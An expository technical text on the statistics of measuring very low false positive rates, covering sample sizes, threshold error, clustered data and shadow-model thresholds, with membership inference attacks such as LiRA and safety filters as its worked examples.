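The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To bound the rate below 0.1%, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995 after rounding up. *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology* (Iyer, 2015), a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the round figure of 3,000. It also gives values to replace the 3 at other confidence levels: 2.3 for 90%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. Bounding the rate below 0.1% with 99.9% confidence therefore requires 6,900 negatives. The approximation is good from about 30 trials upwards. With only 10 trials, the rule gives a limit of 30%,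 while the exact limit is 26%.

"95% confidence" here means that a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.1% or more would pass such a test without a false alarm at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a particular detector that passed has a 95% chance of having a rate below 0.1%, because that chance also depends on how likely a low rate was before the test.

Supporting a claim of a 0.1% false positive rate takes at least about 3,000 negatives, and a good detector may well fail a test that small. A detector with a true rate of 0.05%, half the claimed limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no false positives on 2,995 negatives.

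In a larger test, a detector can produce some false positives and still pass. According to ISO/IEC, 30 errors in n independent trials support a claimed rate of 41/n at 95% confidence. So 30 or fewer false positives in 41,000 negatives support a claim of 0.1%, and the detector with a true rate of 0.05% would pass that test about 98% of the time. With 17,000 negatives, the same calculation allows 10 false positives, and the detector passes about 76% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the number of negatives and the number of false positives allowed before the test starts, because adding negatives after a failure gives a bad detector more chances to pass.

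### The rule of 30

Biometric testers use another rule to estimate an error rate rather than just bound it, which *Biometric Testing Best Practices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) credits to Doddington. An evaluator who has counted at least 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured rate.

With 30 false positives, the standard error is about 1/√30 of the estimated rate. A normal curve has 90% of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the 90% interval extends about 1.645/√30, or 30%, either side of the estimate. At an expected rate of 0.1%, getting 30 false positives requires about 30,000 negative trials. The exact 90% interval for 30 false positives in 30,000 trials is slightly wider, running from 0.072% to 0.136%, or from 28% below the estimate to 36% above it.

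According to Iyer, 95% confidence requires about 50 errors for a margin of ±30%, 386 for ±10% and 1,550 for ±5%. At a rate of 0.1%, a margin of ±5% would therefore require about 1.55 million negatives. Iyer also warns against reading the rule as an instruction to keep testing until 30 errors appear, because the size of the test would then be unknown in advance. The evaluator should instead divide 30 by the expected rate and fix the number of trials at the start.

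Which rule applies depends on what the developer needs to show. A few thousand negatives may be enough to show that a filter's FPR is below 0.1%, provided the true rate is much lower than that. To tell whether the rate is 0.08% or 0.12%, the developer needs around 100,000.

### Resolution and the quarter of a case

The measured FPR is the number of false positives divided by n, the number of negatives, so it can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. With 1,000 negatives, the lowest rate above zero is 0.1%. If a safety filter is tested on 500 benign prompts, its measured FPR cannot fall between 0% and 0.2%. The steps are larger if several negatives share a score, because every threshold flags all of them or none.

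This limit affects one of the most common results in membership inference. Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 non-members in their main CIFAR-10 example. At an FPR of 0.1%, an attack may flag 25 of them, and the exact 95% interval for that rate is about 0.065% to 0.15%. But 0.001% of 25,000 is 0.25, so an attack can stay at or below that rate only if it flags no non-members. "TPR at an FPR of 0.001%" therefore means the share of members that score above every non-member in the test.

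By the rule of three, no false positives among 25,000 supports only a bound of 0.012%, twelve times the reported level. The bound holds even though the evaluator chose the threshold by looking at the same non-members. If the threshold is the highest non-member score, the chance that its true FPR exceeds some rate u is (1 − u)^25,000, the same expression as before. On average, the true FPR of such a threshold is 1 in 25,001, or about 0.004%. (These figures assume independent records with no tied scores.)

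An evaluator would need about 300,000 non-members, with no false positives among them, to bound the false positive rate at 0.001%. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images in total. Software that interpolates linearly between the points of an ROC curve will still return a TPR at 0.001%, but that value falls between the points for zero and one false positives, and no single threshold produced it.

The difference matters when members are rare. The table below shows the PPV for three possible values of the true FPR, assuming LiRA's TPR of 2.2% at this level is exact.

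| True FPR | PPV if 10% of candidates are members | PPV if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001%, as reported | 99.6% | 95.7% |
| 0.004%, the average for such a threshold | 98.4% | 84.7% |
| 0.012%, the 95% bound | 95.3% | 64.9% |

At a prevalence of 10%, even at the bound, LiRA meets the 95% standard that Jebreel and colleagues proposed, so the conclusion that it can reliably identify some members still holds. At a prevalence of 1%, 25,000 non-members are too few to distinguish an attack that is nearly always right from one that is wrong a third of the time.

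Jebreel and Sánchez ran into the same limit when they repeated LiRA on four datasets. They set each threshold on the target model's own scores for a nominal FPR of 0.001%. Every variant of the attack had an achieved FPR of zero, which gave a PPV of 100% at any prevalence. The zero was unavoidable because the datasets were too small. Even the largest, with 197,324 purchase records, leaves only about 98,700 non-members when half the records go into training, and 0.001% of those is 0.99 of a record. Jebreel and Sánchez instead attribute the zero to thresholds that overfit the target model.

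At a nominal false positive rate of 0.001%, the threshold depends on a single extreme score. Jebreel and Sánchez compared thresholds across many CIFAR-10 models and found that the thresholds varied far more at this rate than at 0.1%, where about 25 or more non-members lie above the threshold.

### Why small tests tend to look good

Malware researchers met this problem earlier because virus scanners examine huge numbers of harmless files. Berlin and Saxe (2016), in *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, calculated how many files a test of a malware detector needs. For FPRs between 0.001% and 0.1%, they found that the test needs about a million benign files to estimate the rate within 50% of its true value with 95% confidence. About 10,000 malicious files were enough to estimate the detection rate, even with a much tighter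 margin of 1%.

The figure of one million applies to the low end of their range. Estimating a false positive rate to within ±50% takes about 15 false positives, since (1.96 / 0.5)² is 15.4. An evaluator who accepts that margin needs roughly 1.5 million benign files at a rate of 0.001%, but only 15,000 at 0.1%.

Berlin and Saxe also found that tests with fewer than 100,000 benign files tend to give over-optimistic FPRs. The measured rate equals the true rate on average, but the distribution of small counts is lopsided. If the expected number of false positives is one, 37% of tests will have none and 26% will have two or more, so a single test is more likely to underestimate the rate than to overestimate it. A few tests with three or four false positives bring the average back up to one.

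How long this imbalance lasts also depends on the expected number of false positives. At a true rate of 0.1%, the measured rate is too low in 46% of tests with 10,000 negatives and too high in 42%, so the imbalance is already small. The measured rate is less than half the true rate in 37% of tests with 1,000 negatives, but in only 3% of tests with 10,000. The figure of 100,000 files fits a true rate of 0.001%, at which one false positive is expected.

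Berlin and Saxe checked their analysis by testing their own malware detector on 1.3 million files and on a smaller set. The smaller set had 600,000 files according to the paper's text but 100,000 according to the graph's caption. As they predicted, the detector looked better at low FPRs on the smaller set. This comparison is weak support because a single small test can make a detector look better or worse than it is, so the binomial calculation is a better reason to believe the result.

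Choosing among detectors makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a filter, each on its own 1,000 benign exchanges, and every version has a true FPR of 0.1%. On average, between three and four versions will show no false positives. If the developer keeps one of those and reports its result, the published FPR will be 0% instead of 0.1%.

### Negatives that are not independent

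These calculations assume that each negative is an independent draw. Test sets often violate this, for instance when they contain many conversations from the same user or slightly reworded copies of the same prompt. A detector that wrongly flags one such case will probably flag the others too.

In a worked example, 1,000 users contribute ten benign conversations each, and a filter flags 10 of the 10,000. If the false positives come from ten different users, the relative standard error is about 31%, much the same as for independent trials. If all ten come from one user, it is 100%. The developer has in effect seen one false positive in 1,000 trials, and the next sample of users might contain nobody like that person, or three. These figures come from a formula that ISO/IEC gives for repeated trials. With N users, m trials each and a_i errors for user i, the variance of the measured rate p̂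 is

(1 / (N − 1)) × (Σ a_i² / (m² × N) − p̂²)

The sum uses the square of each user's error count, so ten errors from one user add 100, while one error from each of ten users adds only 10.

Survey statisticians use a simpler formula for planning. If ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group, and each group has m members, n trials are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ten thousand negatives in groups of ten are worth about 5,300 if ρ is 0.1 and about 1,800 if it is 0.5. If each group consists of exact copies, ρ is 1 and the test has only 1,000 real trials. The rule of three then gives a limit of 0.3% when there are no false positives, not the 0.03% that the nominal size suggests.

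In biometrics, repeated cases come from testing the same people more than once. Mansfield and Wayman call the rules of 3 and 30 over-optimistic for this reason, and note that ten samples from each of 100 people give less certainty than one sample from each of 1,000. Iyer writes that the rule of 30 has no mathematical justification when trials reuse the same people. Some people also cause far more errors than others. One or two "wolves", people whose samples often match other people's records, can account for most of a system's false matches.

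Repeated trials are still worth collecting when they take little extra effort. Mansfield and Wayman compare two tests that take the same effort, one with 240 volunteers who make one attempt each and one with 200 volunteers who make six each. By the formula above, the second is better unless ρ is greater than 0.8. ISO/IEC likewise advises testers to recruit as many people as is practical first and then to collect several trials from each.

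An evaluator can account for grouped data in a confidence interval by bootstrapping by group, redrawing whole users instead of single conversations. ISO/IEC describes a version of this for biometric tests and asks for at least 1,000 redrawn samples for a 95% interval. Membership inference tests also need to account for grouping. If researchers train 256 models, each on a random half of 50,000 images, they get 6.4 million scores for non-members, but these come from the same 50,000 images.

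Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, count independent cases at the highest level of grouping, such as patients or batches of cultured cells. Their data show that ignoring the groups can also shift the estimate. They trained a classifier to recognise cell types from about 2,550 light spectra, which came from only five donors or five batches per type. The classifier recognised 91% of the cells from one breast cancer line when they split the spectra at random between training and testing, but 31% when they kept each batch entirely on one side of the split. A detector's FPR can be misleading in the same way if its training data contained near-copies of the test negatives, and adding more such negatives only narrows the interval around the wrong rate.

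## The error in a detection rate whose threshold is estimated

The number of negatives also limits how precisely a test can measure the true positive rate (TPR). To report a TPR at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, an evaluator usually estimates the threshold from the scores of the test negatives. With 10,000 negatives, the evaluator might choose a threshold that exactly 10 of them exceed. Another 10,000 negatives would give a slightly different threshold, and therefore a different TPR for the same positives.

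Medical statisticians call this problem "estimating sensitivity at a fixed specificity", where sensitivity is the TPR and specificity is 1 − FPR.

### The two-part variance

If the evaluator knew the right threshold, the number of positives above it would follow a binomial distribution, and the only error would come from having a limited number of positives. In 1987 Linnet proposed adding a second term for the error in the threshold. Zhou and Qin (2003), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity*, write out the general formula. For n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, it is

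Variance of the TPR = TPR × (1 − TPR) / n₁ + s² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / n₀

A threshold chosen from n₀ negatives typically misses the intended FPR by about √(FPR × (1 − FPR) / n₀), the binomial standard error. This shifts the TPR by s times as much, where s is the slope of the ROC curve at the operating point, or the number of percentage points the TPR gains for each extra point of FPR.

The slope of the ROC curve at a threshold equals the likelihood ratio there. A detector that works well at low FPRs has a steep curve in that region, so small errors in its threshold cause large errors in its detection rate.

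*Asymptotic properties of the sequential empirical ROC, PPV and NPV curves* (Koopmeiners and Feng, 2011) derives the same variance, building on a 1996 result by Hsieh and Turnbull. It assumes continuous scores and a likelihood ratio that stays bounded over the FPRs considered. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) gives the 1996 result only for ranges of FPR that stop short of zero. The formula is therefore a large-sample approximation that needs at least several negatives above the threshold. It doesn't apply to an FPR of 0.001% measured on 25,000 non-members, where the expected number of non-members above the threshold is 0.25.

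### A worked example

Suppose that negative scores follow a normal curve with mean 0 and positive scores a normal curve with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An FPR of 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.09, which 13.8% of positives exceed. The likelihood ratio at a score c is e^(2c − 2), so the slope at the threshold is about 65. With 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, the two standard errors are

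Positives: √(0.138 × 0.862 / 1,000) = 0.011, or 1.1 points

Threshold: 65 × √(0.001 × 0.999 / 10,000) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

Adding their squares and taking the square root gives a total error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval from about 9% to 18%. An evaluator who treated the threshold as exact would report about 12% to 16%. Intervals calculated that way would contain the true TPR only about 64% of the time. Zhou and Qin note Linnet's earlier finding that the coverage of such intervals can be far below their stated confidence level.

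Ten times as many negatives would reduce the total error from 2.3 to 1.3 points, while ten times as many positives would reduce it only to 2.1. Even an unlimited supply of positives would hardly reduce it further.

The formula works reasonably well here even though only ten negatives lie above the threshold. When the threshold is set so that exactly 10 of 10,000 negatives exceed it, its true FPR is between 0.055% and 0.18% in 95% of tests. The TPRs at those two FPRs are 10.3% and 18.3%, close to the range the formula gives for the threshold error alone.

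With real data the evaluator has to estimate the slope too, and can do so from the TPR at half and at double the chosen FPR. In the example these are 9.8% at 0.05% and 19.0% at 0.2%, which gives a slope of 61. If the ROC curve flattens steadily from left to right, the slope cannot exceed TPR / FPR. The threshold error is then at most TPR / √(n₀ × FPR), which is 32% of the TPR when ten negatives are expected above the threshold.

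LiRA's lead on CIFAR-10 is too large for this error to explain. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was 8.4%, compared with 2.2% for the best earlier attack. LiRA's TPR fell to 2.2% at an FPR of 0.001%, which suggests a slope of about 24 at 0.1%. For one model with 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, the threshold would contribute a standard error of 0.5 percentage points and the members 0.2, giving a 95% interval of roughly 7.4% to 9.4% for LiRA's TPR at 0.1%.

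Smaller tests can leave it unclear which of two attacks is better. In *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (2026), a new attack on a heavily overfitted model had a TPR of 6.5% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 2.1% for a simple confidence threshold. The test had 1,000 non-members, so each threshold depended on ten of them, and the paper doesn't treat the difference as a reason to prefer the new attack. By the limit above, the threshold error could be as much as 2.1 points for the new attack and 0.7 points for confidence thresholding, so the 4.4-point gap suggests that the new attack is better but doesn't establish it.

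### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that gives an FPR of 0.1% on the test negatives is not enough for a developer who promises an FPR of at most 0.1%. If 10 of 10,000 negatives exceed the threshold, its true FPR has a 58% chance of being above 0.1%.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, demonstrated the problem with the same two normal curves as in the example. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases, about half of them negatives, and for each dataset chose the lowest threshold that kept the measured FPR at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages the FPR over five parts of the data, worked no better.

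Their solution is to choose the threshold by its rank among the negative scores:

1. Set aside n negatives that played no part in training the detector, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
2. For each rank k, calculate the probability that a threshold at the kth score has a true FPR above the limit α. This is at most v(k) = Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j), summed from j = k to n.
3. Use the lowest rank for which v(k) is no larger than δ, the accepted risk of breaking the promise.

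The sum is a binomial probability. A share α of all negatives score above the ideal threshold, so each of the n negatives has a probability of 1 − α of scoring below it. The kth score is too low only if it is below the ideal threshold, which means that at least k of the n negatives score below it.

With 10,000 negatives, a limit of 0.1% and a maximum risk of 5%, the rule selects the 9,996th score in ascending order as the threshold. This allows four negatives above the threshold, rather than the ten that make up 0.1% of the sample. The risk is then 2.9%, and allowing a fifth negative would raise it to 6.7%.

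The guarantee lowers the detection rate because the threshold must be stricter than the limit requires. The table applies the rule to the example's normal scores, with a limit of 0.1% and a risk of 5%.

| Negatives | Allowed above the threshold | Average true FPR | TPR at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.033% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.050% | 9.8% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% | 12.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 947 | 0.095% | 13.4% |

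No rank gives the guarantee with fewer than 2,995 negatives, the same minimum as under the rule of three. The rank rule assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, but it requires independent negatives from the same distribution as the future ones. If many scores are equal, the guarantee still holds, but the threshold may be stricter than necessary.

Zhao and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for membership inference, that a true non-member has a probability of at most α of getting a p-value of α or less. This probability is averaged over all the calibration sets the attacker might have drawn. In the usual version of this method, with 10,000 calibration records and α at 0.1%, the attacker flags a candidate if at most nine calibration records look at least as much like members as it does. The FPR averages just under 0.1% over many calibration sets, but any one set has a 46%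 chance of giving an FPR above 0.1%. An average may be enough for a researcher who repeats an experiment many times, but a developer who sets one threshold and keeps it for months needs the guarantee from Tong and colleagues.

The guaranteed threshold is a poor choice for comparing attacks, however. In the table, the same detector has a TPR of 9.8% or 12.7% depending only on the number of negatives. A researcher should instead estimate the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% and give an interval that accounts for the error in the threshold.

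### Ties and interpolation

The course text *Continuous diagnostic tests* explains that an ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it. Rounding changes the curve because it makes different scores equal. When a positive and a negative share a score, no threshold can separate them, and the curve has a diagonal segment instead of a step.

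Suppose that a filter gives its maximum score to 300 of 1,000 positives and 50 of 10,000 negatives. The lowest FPR it can have without flagging nothing at all is 0.5%, where its TPR is 30%. The TPR reported at an FPR of 0.1% then depends on the software:

- Linear interpolation between the points (0%, 0%) and (0.5%, 30%) gives 6%.
- Taking the best real threshold with an FPR of at most 0.1% gives 0%.
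- Sorting the cases and breaking ties by their position in the file can give anything from 0% to 30%. If all the positives come first, it gives 30%.

The filter can reach 6% only by flagging a random fifth of the cases with the maximum score. Few developers would deploy such a filter, so 0% is the right figure for a filter with a fixed threshold. The evaluator should also report the 30% at an FPR of 0.5%, since a reader who saw only the 0% might conclude that the filter detects nothing.

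Tied scores affected the comparison in *LeakBoost*. One of the older attacks measures how far an image must change before the model misclassifies it. Its original score, the largest change to any pixel, was often exactly 0 or 1, which made it hard to draw a useful ROC curve. *LeakBoost* replaced this score with a measure of the overall change, which varied more smoothly, so the results reported for that attack are for a modified version.

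Even without ties, small differences in how the threshold is defined matter when few negatives lie near it. With 1,000 negatives, "an FPR of 0.1%" can mean a threshold at the highest negative score, which no negative exceeds, or at the second highest, which one negative exceeds. On average, the true FPR is 0.1% for the first threshold and 0.2% for the second. In the normal example, the TPR is 13.8% at an FPR of 0.1% and 19.0% at an FPR of 0.2%.

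### Choosing the threshold on the test data

When evaluators choose the threshold on the test negatives, the measured FPR matches its target automatically. A reported FPR of exactly 0.1% is therefore no evidence that the threshold is accurate. Evaluators can use half the negatives to set the threshold and the other half to check it, but this makes the threshold less precise. With 5,000 negatives instead of 10,000, the threshold's contribution to the error in the example rises from 2.1 to 2.9 points.

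Tuning the detector on the test data is worse, because the evaluator then picks the version whose score benefits most from chance errors. LeakBoost tuned on 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members and reported results on a separate 10,000 of each. It tuned for performance at FPRs up to 1%, which allow at most 20 false positives among the 2,000 non-members, so it may not have found the best settings. But the separate test kept luck in tuning from inflating the reported figures. LeakBoost considered results at FPRs below 0.1% too unstable to report.

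An evaluator can also report results for a fixed threshold instead of a fixed FPR. In the example, the evaluator would report a TPR of 13.8% ± 2.1 points and an interval of 0.055% to 0.18% for the FPR. This doesn't require estimating the slope, and it suits a filter that a developer is about to deploy. However, it makes detectors harder to compare, since two detectors will rarely have the same FPR.

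*pROC*, which presents a software package for ROC curves, warns that confidence intervals for a fixed threshold and for a fixed FPR differ in meaning. In its example, a clinical grading scale for patients with brain haemorrhage, the 95% interval for the TPR ran from 26% to 54% at one fixed threshold and from 33% to 69% at a fixed FPR of 10%.

### Bootstraps that run out of negatives

The variance formula requires the density of scores at the threshold, which is hard to estimate where scores are sparse. Platt, Hanley and Yang (2000), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity of a Quantitative Diagnostic Test*, therefore proposed a bootstrap interval that resamples both the positives and the negatives. The evaluator has to re-estimate the threshold in each resample, because keeping the original one would leave out the error in the threshold.

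Zhou and Qin found that this interval, which includes corrections for bias and skew, can fail badly in small samples. With 20 positives and 20 negatives, an FPR of 20% and a true TPR of 93%, the nominal 95% interval contained the true TPR only 71% of the time. One of their alternatives, which adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures before computing the TPR, contained it 93% of the time.

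They also applied the methods to a skin-cancer study with 21 melanoma patients and 51 patients with benign lesions. At an FPR of 10%, the estimated TPR was 71%. The older bootstrap gave an interval from 100% to 100%, which doesn't contain the estimate, while their preferred method gave 28.5% to 93.4%. An FPR of 10% is high for membership inference, but the threshold depended on about five negatives, the same number as with 5,000 negatives at an FPR of 0.1%.

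More redraws don't help when the threshold is the highest negative score, as it is for an FPR of 0.001% on 25,000 non-members. About 63% of redraws include that negative, which leaves the threshold unchanged. In another 23%, the threshold drops to the second-highest score. It can never rise, although another 25,000 non-members would have a higher maximum about half the time. The bootstrap therefore misses the lower TPRs that a new test could give.

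At higher false positive rates, the number of redraws does matter. *pROC* recommends 10,000 for a fair estimate of the second significant digit, and reports that its default of 2,000 gives a good estimate of only the first. Huang, Parakati and colleagues (2023), in *Interval estimation for operating characteristic of continuous biomarkers*, have since developed an exact bootstrap, which removes the randomness of the redraws but is still limited to the observed negatives.

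### Partial areas under the curve

*LeakBoost* recommends the partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve up to some maximum FPR, because it should be steadier than the TPR at one FPR. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* defines the area up to 1% FPR as the probability that a random negative is among the top 1% of negatives and a random positive scores higher than it. Dividing the area by the width of the FPR range gives the average TPR over that range.

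The table shows whether it is steadier for the example's normal scores, with 10,000 negatives and 1,000 positives. The errors include variation from both the positives and the estimated thresholds.

| Measure | True value | Standard error, as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 13.8% | 17% |
| Average TPR for FPRs up to 0.1% | 9.2% | 21% |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 37.2% | 6% |
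| Average TPR for FPRs up to 1% | 26.3% | 7% |

The partial AUC up to 1% FPR is much more precise than the TPR at 0.1% FPR, but only because about 96.5% of its area comes from FPRs above 0.1%. A partial AUC that stops at 0.1% FPR is less precise than the TPR at that FPR, because it averages over points determined by even fewer negatives.

LeakBoost's own results show the same dependence on higher FPRs. Against AlexNet, an older image classifier, its average TPR for FPRs up to 1% was 11% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on CIFAR-100. The difference came from the higher FPRs. The two TPRs were nearly equal at an FPR of 0.1%, at 3.1% and 3.4%, but were 20% and 30% at an FPR of 1%.

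Most statistical support for partial areas concerns a different comparison. Wechsung and Konietschke (2021), in *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves*, found that tests based on a partial area often detect differences between medical markers better than tests based on the full AUC. Their partial area also has a minimum acceptable TPR. Their illustrative minimum of 60% would exclude the entire low-FPR part of most membership inference results. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* cautions that comparisons of partial areas can lack statistical power and depend strongly on the range chosen.

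A partial AUC is useful to an evaluator who cares about all FPRs up to 1%, but it doesn't make up for having too few negative examples when the evaluator needs the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

The other remedy is to assume a distribution for the negative scores and calculate the threshold from it. If the scores are normally distributed, the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% is their mean plus 3.09 standard deviations, and every negative helps to estimate it, not just the highest few. In the example, this cuts the threshold's contribution to the error from 2.1 points to 0.5. Getting the same precision from ranks alone would take about 15 times as many negatives.

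The gain depends entirely on the assumed shape being correct. Suppose the negatives actually follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, scaled to the same standard deviation. The same threshold then has an FPR of about 0.5%, five times the intended rate. Collecting more negatives won't reduce it.

Offline LiRA relies on this kind of fit when the attacker flags records whose normal tail probability is below 0.001. Among 128 scores from shadow models trained without the record, the expected number more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean is 0.13 under the normal curve and 0.67 under the t distribution. The data will usually contain too few extreme scores to show which curve is right.

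An evaluator can also assume a shape for the ROC curve instead of the scores, a distinction that Spieker (2024) draws between parametric and semiparametric methods. The standard choice is the binormal curve,

TPR = Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(FPR))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a and b are fitted to the data. It requires only that some rescaling would make both sets of scores normal. In the example, a is 2 and b is 1.

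The CIFAR-10 results show that a curve fitted to the middle of the data can predict the tail badly. If b is 1, the loss attack's balanced accuracy of 59.4% implies a TPR of about 0.45% at an FPR of 0.1%, and LiRA's 63.8% implies about 0.9%. Carlini and colleagues measured 0.0% and 8.4%, respectively. Fitting b as well would bring the curve closer to the data, but most of the data would still come from FPRs far above 0.1%. Koopmeiners and Feng use the empirical curve because the parts of the curve that matter often lie in the tails, where a wrong assumption does the most damage.

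A more cautious approach fits a generalised Pareto distribution, which approximates the tails of many common distributions, to only the highest 1% of negative scores. The middle of the score distribution can then be irregular, but the approach still assumes that the tail has a regular shape from the point where the fit begins. With 10,000 negatives, the fit uses 100 scores to find a threshold that about ten of them exceed, which is a modest extrapolation. Using the same 100 scores for an FPR of 0.001% would extend the curve well beyond the highest observed score. Checking that the threshold has that FPR would take hundreds of thousands of new negatives, as many as measuring it without a fitted curve.

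## The intended and the achieved false positive rate

When an evaluator sets a detector's threshold to give a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, the nominal FPR is 0.1%. The achieved FPR is the rate that threshold gives on the data where the detector runs. The two differ because of sampling error, since the evaluator sets the threshold using a limited number of negatives. They also differ when the scores change, for instance because an attacker reuses a threshold from one model on another, or because a developer updates the model that a filter reads. Using more negatives reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct for a change in the scores.

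Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives an example where the intended and achieved rates differ only through sampling error. Berlin set thresholds for a credit-card fraud detector on 59,706 legitimate transactions and checked them on another 139,315 from the same dataset. The threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate achieved 0.1005%, and the one set for 0.01% achieved 0.0093%, or 13 false positives. The close match at 0.1% is partly luck. Only about 60 transactions exceeded that threshold when Berlin set it and about 140 did in the check, so a relative difference of 15% would have been ordinary.

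### Why AUC cannot reveal a shift

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by the same amount, AUC stays the same, but some negatives that were just below the threshold are now above it.

The table continues the earlier worked example, in which scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. The threshold stays at 3.09 while all the scores shift.

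| Change in every score | FPR | TPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.017% | 5.6% | 0.92 |
| None | 0.10% | 13.8% | 0.92 |
| +0.5 | 0.48% | 27.8% | 0.92 |
| +1 | 1.8% | 46.4% | 0.92 |

The rest of the ROC curve doesn't change either. An evaluator who recalculated the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% would get 13.8% in every row, because that calculation picks a new threshold each time. To see the change, the evaluator has to keep the old threshold and count the negatives that exceed it. A developer who counted only the positives might see the detection rate double and mistake that for an improvement.

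The same shift in scores multiplies the FPR by more when the threshold is stricter. On the same normal curve, raising every score by half a standard deviation multiplies the FPR by 2.5 if the threshold was set for 5%, by 4.8 if it was set for 0.1%, and by 8.3 if it was set for 0.001%.

### Thresholds from shadow models

An outside attacker doesn't know which records a target model trained on, so they can't use the target's labelled scores to set a threshold. Jayaraman and colleagues described a procedure for choosing a threshold with a given maximum FPR when the attacker knows only the data distribution, the training procedure and the model's architecture. Most later evaluations still set the threshold on the target's labelled scores.

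Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues measured how much this matters for LiRA. They trained 256 models on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the images, and used each model once as the target. They set the threshold for each target in two ways:

- The target-set threshold comes from the target's own scores on records whose membership is known.
- The shadow-set threshold is the median of the thresholds that the other 255 models would need for the same nominal FPR.

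They repeated the experiment with different training recipes. Models trained with the baseline recipe were overconfident on their training data, with an average loss 71 times as high on new images as on training images. A regularised recipe added more alterations of the images, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and a stronger penalty on large weights. This cut the ratio to 1.9 and raised accuracy on new images from 93.6% to 94.1%. Another recipe also started from a model pretrained on other images.

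The table gives online LiRA's results with shadow-set thresholds at a nominal FPR of 0.001%. The figures are averages over the 256 targets, and the FPR column also gives the standard deviation across targets. The last two columns give the positive predictive value (PPV).

| Training recipe | Achieved FPR | TPR | PPV if 10% are members | PPV if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.002% ± 0.003% | 3.99% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
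| Regularised | 0.033% ± 0.466% | 0.22% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Regularised and pretrained | 0.017% ± 0.045% | 0.08% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

On the baseline models, the thresholds carried over about as well as sampling error allows. With 25,000 non-members per model, each threshold is roughly the highest non-member score. If all the models had the same score distribution, the median of those highest scores would have a true FPR of about 0.003%, and the measured rate would vary around that by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.003%. The small dataset explains why the achieved rate exceeds the nominal rate, and there is no sign that the score distributions differ between models.

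The regularised models are different, but a single outlier accounts for most of their 0.033% average. The standard deviation is 14 times the mean, and because an FPR can't be negative, this is possible only if the attack had an FPR above 6% on at least one of the 256 targets. That target alone must account for at least three quarters of the average, and the other 255 averaged less than 0.01%. The shadow-set threshold was thus a few times too lenient on most targets and failed completely on one, where it flagged more than 1,500 non-members. An attacker without labels has no direct way to notice such a failure.

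The PPV of about 67% can also mislead, because it is the average of 256 separate PPVs. At a TPR of 0.22%, the attack flags about 56 members. Its PPV is 100% if it flags no non-members, but a single false positive lowers the PPV to 36% when 1% of candidates are members. Calculating the PPV from the average TPR and FPR instead gives only about 6%, mostly because of the one target where the threshold failed. An attacker who expects two in three flags to be correct would therefore overestimate the PPV for some targets and underestimate it for others.

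Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues attribute the lower PPVs mainly to thresholds that miss their nominal FPR, but some of their other results suggest that the lower TPR is the cause. LiRA with one shared variance had the same achieved FPR, 0.002% ± 0.003%, on the baseline and the regularised models, but its PPV with 1% members fell from 93% to 80% because its TPR fell from 2.9% to 0.64%. On CIFAR-100, online LiRA with separate variances had an achieved FPR of 0.003% on the baseline models and 0.002% on the regularised ones, yet its TPR fell from 4.7% to 0.3% and its PPV from 95% to 70%.

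The failures were concentrated in the versions of LiRA with separate variances. The offline version had an achieved FPR of 0.262% ± 4.138% on the regularised CIFAR-10 models, which implies that it flagged about two thirds of the non-members on at least one target. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a shared variance is more robust when models aren't overfitted. They argue that regularisation brings members' and non-members' scores closer together, so the most extreme likelihood ratios depend more on chance variation between training runs.

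The results at a nominal FPR of 0.1% are similar. On the baseline models, the achieved FPR was 0.101% ± 0.022%, and sampling error alone would produce almost exactly that spread. On the regularised models, it was 0.189% ± 0.871% with separate variances and 0.103% ± 0.032% with a shared one. An attacker who can train many shadow models but can't check the threshold would do better with the shared variance on the regularised models, since it also had the higher TPR (3.5% against 2.8%).

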